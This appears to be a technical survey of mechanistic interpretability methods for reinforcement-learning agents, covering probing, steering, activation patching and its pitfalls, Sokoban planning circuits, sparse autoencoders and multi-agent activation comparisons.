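A researcher can measure an intervention's effect on the next action by comparing the policy's action probabilities before and after it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the original list of probabilities and q the new one, it is

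KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Suppose an intervention moves the probabilities of going left, straight on and right from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The agent still prefers to go left, so if it always takes its most probable action, the intervention doesn't change what it does at that step. Moving from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) gives a divergence of only 0.007 nats, a quarter as large, but changes the preferred action. A positive divergence therefore shows that the intervention changed the output, but we also need to know whether the agent's choice changed, and in which direction.

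The researcher should then let the episode run to its end, because an agent may take one odd step and return to its old route, or a slight change may grow as the agent sees new things and its partner reacts. As when hiding observations, the best outcome to record is the specific one the hypothesis predicts, such as going through the left door. Total reward is less informative because it also falls if the intervention merely damages the policy.

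### A planning agent in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the standard for this kind of work on a single agent. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a box pushed to the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planning procedure or model of what its moves would do, but after training it solved 97.3% of new levels.

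The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers could probe each square separately. Each of the three recurrent layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, if it ever did. Another predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes on the raw observation. Giving the probes the numbers for neighbouring squares as well helped little, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

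Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In example levels, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and routes that could not work disappeared from the plan. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate as the network kept updating. They also built levels that the agent could ruin by blocking a corridor with its first push. The agent needed no extra steps before moving to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, and three when it was 14. This is consistent with the agent searching along the corridor, since a longer search takes more time.

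For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for entering a square to the first square of the long route, until the agent entered it. In a second set of levels, they did the same with two routes for a box. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

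| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five trained probes, or five untrained ones scaled to a similar length. There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

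The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. For the agent's route, the standard deviation was between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent often and others hardly ever. Perhaps almost any disturbance in the squares of the short route can divert the agent from that route. A researcher who tried only one random vector might have concluded that the probe's direction worked no better than a random one, or greatly overestimated its advantage. A further control, adding the correct vectors to the wrong squares, would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of squares.

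Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the vectors. Interventions failed when the vectors were too weak or too strong, and the researchers attribute the failures at high strength to activations outside their normal range. Leaving out the "never" vectors made the interventions less successful, especially for the agent's own route.

Their most persuasive interventions made the agent play better. In 200 levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the agent still needed, and the agent solved none of them without extra time. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Merely disrupting the network would probably not do this consistently. The result depended on the layer, though. At layer 2, the vectors for the agent's steps were highly successful, while those for the box did no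 better than random ones.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the best place to intervene. In a version of the agent with nine layers, probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions at layer 6 redirected the box much more often. In a feed-forward network trained on the same puzzle, interventions at the first layer were very successful, even though probes were more accurate at later layers. Both networks also needed intervention vectors four times the original strength. A researcher who used the original strength and intervened only at the layer with the most accurate probe could easily have concluded that these networks don't use their plans.

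### Two agents and three corridors

In 2026, Calvin Cao tried to extend this method to a partner's plans. His blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes an informal study that has not been replicated. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid, and each has a goal at the end of one of three corridors. They receive a penalty if they collide in a bottleneck. Each agent can see the other move but doesn't know the other's goal. The network is a modified version of the Sokoban agent's, so its memory is also laid out like the grid.

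A linear probe on A's memory predicted which corridor B would choose. Its macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each corridor and averages the results, rose from about chance (0.344) at step zero to 0.903 by step five. The low starting score suggests that the probe was not simply relying on A's own goal, which could have given a score of about 0.5 if the agents' goals always differed.

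Cao then added the probe's vector for a corridor to A's memory during an episode. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its route did not change. Of the three corridor vectors, only the right-hand one shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did, by a factor of 1.35. Even if the corridor vectors were no different from random ones, at least one of the three would have a larger effect than a single random vector three times out of four. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think the policy uses the probe's direction.

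Both agents ran the same network, which Cao recognises as a serious confound. He intends to train separate networks in future.

His attempts at harder tasks ran into other problems. Two agents trained on ordinary Sokoban levels did not learn to cooperate. One solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner to avoid the penalty for moving, so there was no coordination to explain. He then tried existing Overcooked agents, whose networks compress the 5 × 5 kitchen into a flat list of 64 numbers before it reaches the memory, so no group of numbers corresponded to a particular square. When he injected a direction associated with dishes, the team's score fell by 20 points, but he could not tell what the agent now represented about the dishes. Without a random control, he also could not rule out that the injection had simply damaged the network's computation.

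Patching is possible even with a flat memory, which can't be edited one square at a time. A researcher could record two runs that differ only in which cook is holding the dish, swap the complete memory between them, and check whether the agent then acts as if the other cook were holding it.

### Why an injection may fail

The corridor task may have given A no reason to change its route. A's own goal determines which corridor it needs, so knowing B's corridor could only help A decide whether to wait or go first. Counting delays at the bottleneck would have been a better test than checking whether A changed its route.

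Cao's explanation is that the direction that best predicts B's corridor differs from the one the policy uses. This can easily happen if, for example, one unit in A's memory records B's goal perfectly but has no effect on A's actions, while a second unit records it with some noise and affects them. The probe puts nearly all its weight on the first unit because it is more accurate. Steering along the probe's direction then changes a unit that doesn't affect A's actions, even though A does use information about B.

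The researcher can check for this by steering with the average hidden state when B goes right minus the average when B goes left. Both units differ between these averages, so this vector changes both. The problem could be severe in Cao's network, where a linear layer reduces the memory's 2,016 outputs to 256. At least 1,760 independent directions in those outputs therefore have no immediate effect on anything after that layer, although they may affect later steps because the memory carries them forward.

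The network may also store the information more than once. If all three layers record B's goal, changing one may have little effect. Ablation has the same weakness. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher alters another part of a network. Researchers can address this by changing every layer of the memory together.

Another possibility is that the next observation overwrites the injected information. By step five, A may be able to see B in its corridor, so A no longer needs to remember where B is going. The researcher can hide B after the injection, or repeat the injection at every step, as Bush and colleagues did with some of their vectors. The researcher can also measure how long an injection lasts by giving the network the same observations with and without it and comparing the hidden states. If the difference halves at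 each step, only about 3% of it remains after five steps.

The probe's label may only roughly match what the policy represents. When Bush and colleagues studied an agent in a simplified Pac-Man game, they found little sign of the plans they had seen in Sokoban. Probes worked better when limited to the agent's next 16 steps, but the agent often seemed to plan as far as some target, such as a pill, so the 16-step label was probably still approximate.

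The injected state may also be so unnatural that the network can't respond to it properly. Trying a range of strengths helps detect this, and patching in a complete hidden state from a real run largely avoids it, so such a patch is a good first test after a failed injection. If the patch changes A's behaviour in the predicted way, the memory matters, and the researcher can replace smaller and smaller parts of the state to find which ones matter. If the patch has no effect even with B hidden, A probably doesn't use its memory of B in that situation.

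### When patching succeeds for the wrong reason

Patching can also produce the predicted behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three units that copies a number x from its input to its output. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

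Suppose a researcher now patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The formula for patching one direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the researcher had found where the network stores x, but the patch produced it by using the difference between the runs in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally silent.

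To detect this, the researchers split a direction into a part that the next layer uses and a part that it doesn't, then patch only the part it uses. If the direction is genuine, most of the effect should remain. They tried this on the language model GPT-2, with the same kind of recipient-naming sentences that Sutter and colleagues used. Patching an optimised direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching only the part that the next layer uses reduced it by 13.5%. Replacing all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. Something is probably wrong when patching part of a layer has a much larger effect than patching all of it. In the same test, a direction in the model's main stream of activations kept most of its effect.

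Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the evidence from real models is weak. Patches in layers of the suspect type changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Both points seem fair. The patches did shift the model's preference, but anyone who also counted changed answers would have found few.

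Wu and colleagues also show that the test can reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, they apply it to the third unit, which does carry the signal, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, their calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, and scaling it back to length 1 gives 5. The misleading direction gives 2.6 at reduced length and also 5 at full length. The test therefore rejects both directions at reduced length and accepts both at full length, because the network has a single output that depends on only one direction. This example can't show how well the test works in larger networks.

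Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examine the more general problem of unnatural states. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first value from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In a coordinating agent, a partial patch might combine "B is going left" with a memory of B standing deep in the right-hand corridor. Such a state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk with a penalty that keeps patched states closer to natural ones, though they don't consider it a final solution.

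Distance from natural states does not reliably show which successful interventions to distrust. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence but could respond to interventions, and switching them off showed which successes depended on them. Two common measures of distance identified these successes worse than guessing on a pronoun task, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.21 and 0.46, and never exceeded 0.62 on any task. Successes that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than other successes.

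A better test is to check what happens after the intervention. Liu and Chen recorded the normal range of every later unit, held the units within those ranges during the patched run, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test identified wrong-mechanism successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. When only the combination of values was unusual, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. The same test would take little compute on a small policy, but the researcher would also have to apply it at later time steps, because a recurrent network carries the effects forward.

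Optimised searches are especially likely to find such pathways. When the models contained the more detectable kind, 81% to 100% of the successes that distributed alignment search found on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In one unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30% on one task, but only when the researchers barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information. So the problem seems uncommon in ordinary use, at least in the form this test can detect. Still, a direction found by optimisation needs more checking than a complete state copied from a real run.

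### Replaying the partner or letting it respond

Copying A's complete hidden state may copy a decision as well as information about B, because A may already have decided to go left after seeing B walk to the right. A bell can again separate the two, this time by making the same information lead to different doors. Suppose it rings in half the rounds, after B has disappeared. The agents earn a point for choosing the same door if it rings and different doors if it doesn't.

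The researcher trains the agents on this version, then records a base run in which B heads left and a source run in which B heads right. A stands still while it watches, so its position is the same in both. Just after B disappears, before the bell could ring, the researcher copies A's hidden state from the source run into the base run. If the copied state stores where B was going, A should go left when the bell is silent and right when it rings. If it stores a plan to go left instead, A should go left in both cases.

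The researcher continues each patched run in two ways. In one, B repeats its actions from the base run regardless of what A does. In the other, B's policy chooses its actions, and B can see A through the screen, though A can't see B. Both versions also need a control patch from another run in which B headed left. The table gives invented results for rounds without the bell.

| Hidden state given to A | B's actions | A goes left | Collisions |
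|---|---|---|---|
| From a run where B headed left | Replayed | 4% | 4% |
| From a run where B headed right | Replayed | 90% | 90% |
| From a run where B headed left | Free | 4% | 1% |
| From a run where B headed right | Free | 90% | 12% |

Replaying B's actions isolates the effect of A's memory on A's behaviour. B takes the same actions in the first two rows, so the rise from 4% to 90% must come from the hidden state that the researcher replaced. The replay is valid only until A gets in B's way, because B's recorded move might then fail and leave B in a different position.

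Letting B respond measures the effect on the pair. In this example, B usually sees A coming and changes doors, so collisions rise by only 11 points. Somebody who ran only this version and looked only at the score might conclude that A hardly uses its memory, when B is actually correcting A's mistakes. A patch can also change the collision rate only when B is free to respond. If the patch makes A hesitate, for example, a replayed B would carry on as before, but a free B might take the hesitation as a signal and change doors. The explanation would then have to include B's network as well as A's.

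If A could see B throughout, A's choices might also differ between the two versions, because a free B could do new things that A would react to. The researcher would then have to compare the agents' actions step by step to find where the runs first diverge and which agent changed first.

This design also deals with the confound in Cao's experiment. A runs the same network with both hidden states, so even if A and B share weights, the shared weights alone can't explain why A chooses a different door.

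## From decoded variables to the computation in the weights

Suppose the patching tests show that, in the two-door game, A's hidden state contains the direction B was heading, and that replacing this value changes which door A chooses. We still wouldn't know how seeing B sets the value, how the value survives five steps behind the screen, or how it makes A go left. To find out, a researcher has to read the weights.

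### Setting, keeping and using a memory

A single unit could do the whole job:

m_t = tanh(w m_{t−1} + u s_t)

The input s_t is 1 when A sees B heading right, −1 when A sees B heading left, and 0 when the screen hides B. The output weights make the log-odds of A going left equal to 4m_t, so a positive m_t favours the left door.

If w is 2 and u is 3, one glimpse of B heading right sets m to 0.995. While the screen blocks A's view of B, the unit feeds its value back to itself, so after five steps m is still 0.96 and A goes left 98% of the time. If w were 0.5, m would fall to 0.03 and A would go left only 53% of the time. A unit like this can hold a value indefinitely only if w is greater than 1.

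The weight u determines what happens if B turns back just before it disappears. With u at 3, seeing B head left once moves m from 0.96 to −0.80, and m then settles at −0.96. With u at 1, m only drops to 0.72 and then climbs back to 0.96, so A acts on the original direction and collides with B. The two agents behave almost identically in ordinary rounds, and the same probe would work on both, but someone who reads their weights can predict this difference before testing it.

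Trained networks usually spread such a job over many units, so tracing it takes several steps:

1. Find candidate units, whose activations differ between rounds in which B went left and rounds in which B went right, and use patching to check that they matter.
2. For each candidate, multiply every incoming weight by the activation it carries. A large weight from a unit that is always zero contributes nothing. The biggest contributions show what sets the unit and what maintains it. Do the same for the outgoing weights to see what the unit affects.
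3. Write down a simpler algorithm that these connections would carry out.
4. Cut a connection that the algorithm relies on and check that the predicted failure follows. Then run the algorithm in place of the network on new rounds and count the disagreements.

### Plans stored as maps

The fullest analysis of this kind in reinforcement learning is of a single agent that plays Sokoban. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.29-million-weight network with the same architecture as the agent Bush and colleagues probed. Their own probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the same network's weights to find out how it forms these plans.

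The hidden state holds 96 numbers for each square of the board. Each of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map called a channel. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that they could read many of them without a probe. For example, if a square is active in a "box right" channel, the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

| Group | Channels | What the channels represent |
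|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where boxes will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, repeated across the board |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
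| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. They hold the plan.

### How the network builds and follows a plan

Each layer updates its channels with kernels, which are 3 × 3 blocks of weights. A kernel computes a square's new value from that square and its eight neighbours, and the network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board.

The first kernels respond to the picture of the level by activating a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Other kernels then extend the plan from these squares. In a "box right" channel, one kernel extends a route forwards from the box by passing activation from each square to the square on its right, and another extends a route backwards from the target by passing activation to the left. Routes can turn because other kernels pass activation between channels for different directions.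 These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a route in a straight line, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

Walls, boxes and targets add negative values that stop a route from spreading through them. If a route runs into a wall, the same extension kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few squares. Another route can then take over.

When two routes leave a box in different directions, their channels inhibit each other at that square, and the stronger suppresses the weaker in a winner-takes-all mechanism. This would be a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, so the network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel. Once the first push is over, the inhibition stops and the later push moves into a short-term channel.

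The network then turns the plan for the boxes into a plan for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so a kernel copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel one square higher. Four channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread that move across the board, where the output layers read it. After the agent moves, the new observation cancels the plan at its new position, which removes the move it just made.

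### Tests of the proposed algorithm

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' previous values and let the network recompute them from the current observation. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The comparison between equal numbers of channels matters most, because erasing more channels would probably do more damage anyway.

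They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and counted a success if any of the alternatives worked. Editing the pooled next-action channels succeeded 99.7% of the time, but these channels feed the output layers, so this is weak evidence about planning. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for the earlier probes. The difference is small given the margins of error, and the probe figure comes from the 2024 paper's hard levels, while the later work mostly used medium ones. For agent movement, the channels did much better than the probes, at 53.2% against 20.7%.

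Tests of individual mechanisms are more revealing. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, as the winner-takes-all account predicts. Another test, on cases from 512 levels, changed negative values to positive ones to block backtracking. This preserved the neighbouring part of the plan 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels, where negative values also have other causes.

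The network normally chooses the shorter of two routes. If it does so only because shorter routes finish growing first, a head start should make it choose a longer one. The researchers set the starting hidden state so that a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 each had two squares left to fill in, and the network took the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left, the network took the shorter one. The researchers tested this on a single level, but the result is hard to explain if the network measures the length of its routes.

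The result also bears on whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The later work found that routes compete by the strength of their activations. That strength partly serves the function of a value because it helps determine which route is chosen, but it doesn't reflect the penalty for each step, so it isn't an estimate of reward in the usual sense.

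Knowing the algorithm also helped fix a failure. Activation fades as a route grows, so the network fails on boards much bigger than the 10 × 10 ones it trained on. For example, if each extension kept 90% of the activation, 35% would remain after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 raised the largest zig-zag level the network could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic.

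The main analysis covers one network, but four others from separate training runs had similar channels and extension kernels, and most of the four showed the winner-takes-all pattern. These features are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### What the analysis leaves out

The researchers describe their account as partial. They can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another and back, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. They tested the parts of the algorithm separately but did not run the whole algorithm in place of the network, so nobody knows how often the two would choose the same action.

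The labels are also approximate. A linear combination of present objects and future moves had a correlation of 66% with the box-movement channels, 48% with the combined channels and 40% with the unlabeled channels. The combined channels scored only slightly higher than the unlabeled ones, which suggests that their label misses much of what they contain. The analysis also simplifies the network by mostly ignoring each layer's second memory, the cell state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%.

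Several features of the task and the network made even this much possible. The memory is laid out like a map, so every activation has a location. One channel affects another through a kernel of only nine weights, and reading them explains that effect on every square. Activation moves one square per update, so researchers can watch a route grow. The layers that process the picture are linear, so the researchers could combine them into a single readable kernel. The agent sees the whole Sokoban board, and its future moves can be used as labels for its plan.

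Most coordinating agents lack these advantages. Mon-Williams and colleagues decoded a partner's speed from a recurrent network whose 128 units have no positions on a map. Tracing how that network estimates speed would require going through thousands of recurrent weights without knowing in advance which units belong together.

Small networks that respond to another player are easier to explain. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a language model the weights of recurrent networks with 32 hidden units that play repeated two-player games. The model was asked to write each network's strategy as a state machine, a list of internal states with an action for each and rules for moving between them. It succeeded in 62 of 66 attempts. But the networks came from a compiler or learned from examples of a chosen strategy, so none had learned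 to coordinate through reward.

Recovering a strategy is also easier than locating it in the weights. A simple search that only queried the networks' behaviour recovered all eight test strategies after 256 queries. But when Crayton changed one output of a working network and asked the language model to repair it, only 4 of 18 attempts succeeded.

### Sparse autoencoders

When individual units don't have clear meanings, a sparse autoencoder may find directions that do. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from them. *SAEPO* (2026) gives the standard form:

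f = σ(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations x̂. The second part, S(f), is usually the sum of the feature strengths and favours explanations that use few features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains.

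In the earlier example, two units represent three things: a nearby partner, an open door and a heavy box. An autoencoder with three features could learn one direction for each. It would then encode the activations (−0.5, 0.87) as the "door open" feature at full strength and the other two at zero.

As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the strengths assigned to features and removes weak features entirely. Suppose only one feature is present, with true strength s and a direction of length 1. The loss for assigning it strength a is (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is set to zero. A weak representation of a partner's intention could therefore be missing from the features even if the policy relies on it.

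Researchers have only begun to apply this method to policies, mostly those of single agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that must place shapes in buckets according to rules. Its autoencoder also learns to predict the agent's action scores, which steers it towards features related to decisions. The study rates a feature by its precision, which is how often a concept, such as a particular bucket, is present when the feature is active. A feature can have high precision and still miss most cases of the concept, so the study also measures how many cases the features cover together.

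*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares features with events in a robot's behaviour that the researchers identify independently of the autoencoder. It warns against assuming that a policy's features will separate cleanly. Neither precision nor a match with events shows that the policy uses a feature, so features need the same controls and interventions as probes.

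### What changed during Diplomacy training

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the largest application to a multi-agent game in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Full-Press Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate in ordinary language. The data consist of 6,400 game records from two training runs, one in which the model improved and one in which it didn't. Most of the analysis uses 900 records from the successful run.

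The autoencoder came from a different model, Gemma 3, which read the game records as text, and it did not examine the trained model itself. The researchers looked for features that became more or less active in the player's writing as training went on. A language model described each feature and rated how interesting it was, and the researchers discarded the low-rated ones. The language model then grouped similar features into "Meta-Features", such as talking like an emperor or dividing the map into "your area" and "my area".

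To validate the descriptions, the researchers had language models judge which of two short passages came from later in training. Giving them the description significantly improved their answers for 26 of 29 Meta-Features, but for only 9 of 20 single features. Three of the 14 hypotheses that a language model had produced by summarising the games helped.

People's opinions did not match these results. Three experts rated 54 hypotheses, and on average found the summaries slightly more helpful (0.90 out of 1) than the Meta-Features (0.85), and single features much less helpful (0.63). In a second study, 32 people tried to pick the later passage. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from the autoencoder improved their accuracy, compared with only one of the 6 from summaries. The description of dividing the map raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about using foreign languages lowered it by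 28. The 277 responses were spread over 18 hypotheses, so the figure for each hypothesis is very uncertain.

The method did reveal useful things about training. A feature for correctly ending a phase of the game distinguished the successful run from the failed one about three batches before their rewards diverged. Another feature showed the model sending duplicate messages, which earned a small reward. The model had also started writing duplicate diary entries, even though these earned no reward.

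The researchers also added ten of the discovered behaviours to an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games in each condition and a t-statistic of 2.91. The improvement needs confirmation because, if the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games would produce a t-statistic of about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance, while 20 games would produce 2.91.

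All of this describes how the player's behaviour changed over training. The features can detect whether the player increasingly proposes to divide the map, but the study doesn't provide a circuit for coordination because they don't identify the computation that produces the proposal or how another player's reply affects the next move.

### Proposals for multi-agent policies

Poupart and colleagues argue that researchers should use such methods on multi-agent policies much more, mainly because the methods work on a finished network and so don't restrict its design. Policies built to be readable, by contrast, may perform worse or become hard to scale as the number of agents grows. Researchers can also apply these methods during training to follow what each agent learns.

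They call their suggestions "speculative" and report no experiments. The table separates what they propose from the earlier results they cite in support.

| Proposal | Earlier result |
|---|---|
| Use sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find teams of agents with similar roles | Researchers had used internal representations to decide which agents should share weights |
| Extract the circuit that chooses actions from a network that also estimates value | Circuit analysis had recovered algorithms for addition |
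| Steer agents to cooperate more or to spread out over different goals | Steering had changed which goal a single agent pursued |
| Probe each agent during training to see when abilities appear | Probes had tracked concepts learned by the game-playing program AlphaZero |

Only the first of these results concerns several agents, and it doesn't explain how they coordinate. The methods can be applied to any network, but the most detailed result, from the Sokoban work, came from one with an unusually readable memory. This complicates the argument that the methods suit any architecture. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can mislead, and call for better ways to evaluate them.

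### What two agents would add

Three arXiv searches on 4 December 2026, covering papers since 2025, found no circuit-level account of how separately acting reinforcement-learning policies coordinate. An older study, or one not listed on arXiv, could exist.

Some work comes close to tracing the computation behind coordination. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) looks inside language models as they choose actions in two-player games, but the histories of play are synthetic and no second policy responds to the model's choices. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) trains twelve agents by reinforcement learning and detects groups from their internal representations, but it does not trace the computation that connects the members.

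In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023) studied pairs of small neural controllers produced by simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning. They found 26 that performed consistently well, analysed how the two agents' dynamics sustain their interaction, and tested agents with partners whose controllers differed from their own. Their work suggests that a joint analysis is feasible for very small networks.

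In Cao's experiment, one agent left the task to the other. Extending the Sokoban analysis to two agents would require a task where this isn't possible. Suppose A and B have separate networks and must push boxes through a corridor one square wide. The researcher would first look for channels in A's network that predict B's route, then check that they still predict it when B's goal changes but A's doesn't.

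The next question is how those channels affect A's own plan. Unlike a wall, B blocks a square only for a moment. The known path channels separate roughly the next 10 steps from later ones, which is too coarse to tell whether A and B will enter the corridor at the same time. A would need to represent timing more precisely or use a simpler rule, such as waiting whenever B is near the entrance.

A's plan for B would also have to change when B does something unexpected. In the single-agent network, the agent's own movement erases each completed step from the plan. With two agents, the researcher would need to find the weights that compare B's actual movement with the route A predicted and correct the prediction.

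If B's predicted route inhibits A's route through the corridor, then cutting the kernels that carry this inhibition should make A enter the corridor when it ought to wait. A should still be able to avoid walls and push boxes. The researcher should run this test both with B's actions replayed and with B free to respond.

The same analysis of B's network would show what makes B take its route and whether it responds to A's waiting. Running both simplified algorithms together in the simulator should then reproduce which agent goes first, including with partners from other training runs. If A always gives way to its original partner but blocks a new one, the explanation must also include the convention that the first pair learned.

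## Comparing the activations of several agents

Studying each agent's network separately can miss information that the agents share, or that is present only in their combined activations. Suppose agent A has seen which row of a grid contains a target and agent B has seen which column. A probe on one agent's activations finds only the row or the column, while a probe on both agents' activations finds the exact square. The pair has information that neither agent has alone, and the next question is whether their behaviour ever combines the row and column.

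A probe also needs a label, and the researcher may not know in advance what the agents have in common. By recording all the agents at once, the researcher can find activity that varies together across them and then investigate what it represents.

### Recording and aligning

The researcher saves every agent's activations at every step, along with its observations and actions, the state of the environment and the random seed. If agent A moves at step 10, agent B may first see the move at step 11, so A's influence on B appears one step late. The researcher can account for this delay by comparing the agents at several lags. Trying several lags makes a good match by chance more likely, so the researcher should pick the best lag on one set of episodes and measure the match on another. If episodes differ in length, the researcher can align them on an event, such as the moment the first agent reaches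 a doorway.

Activations that change slowly often match by accident. Suppose two unrelated activations each have a correlation of ρ with their own value one step earlier, and this correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps. For judging whether they match, T steps are then worth only about

T × (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.95, 1,000 steps are worth about 51, and chance correlations between the agents have a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.03. A correlation of 0.2 from one long episode is therefore unremarkable. Many separate episodes are better evidence than a single long one.

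### Shared and private dimensions

Two networks may have different numbers of units, and even identical networks can store the same thing in different places if they trained separately. The researcher therefore looks for matching directions rather than matching units. Let X hold A's activations, with one row per time step and one column per unit, and let Y hold B's. After subtracting each column's average, the covariances between all of A's units and all of B's are

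C = XᵀY / T

The researcher then finds a direction u in A and a direction v in B, each of length 1, that maximize uᵀCv, the covariance between A's activity along u and B's activity along v. The singular value decomposition of C gives the best pair, then the best pair at right angles to those, and so on. Statisticians call this method partial least squares. For example, if A's first unit and B's second unit both follow a light, and their other units vary independently, the best pair is u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1).

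If the columns of U are the first k directions in A, then P = UUᵀ projects A's activations onto them, and any hidden state h splits into its average and two further parts:

h = h̄ + P(h − h̄) + (I − P)(h − h̄)

The middle term is the shared part and the last term is the private part. B's activations split in the same way.

A related method, canonical correlation analysis, maximizes correlation instead of covariance. It can find weak shared signals that partial least squares overlooks, but it needs a lot of data. For example, if two networks of 128 units contain only random noise and are recorded for 200 steps, subtracting the averages leaves 199 dimensions of variation over time. Each network's activity spans 128 of them, so the two must overlap in at least 128 + 128 − 199 = 57. The method will find 57 pairs of directions with a correlation of 1, all of them meaningless. Fitting the directions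 on some episodes and measuring the correlation on others exposes these false correlations.

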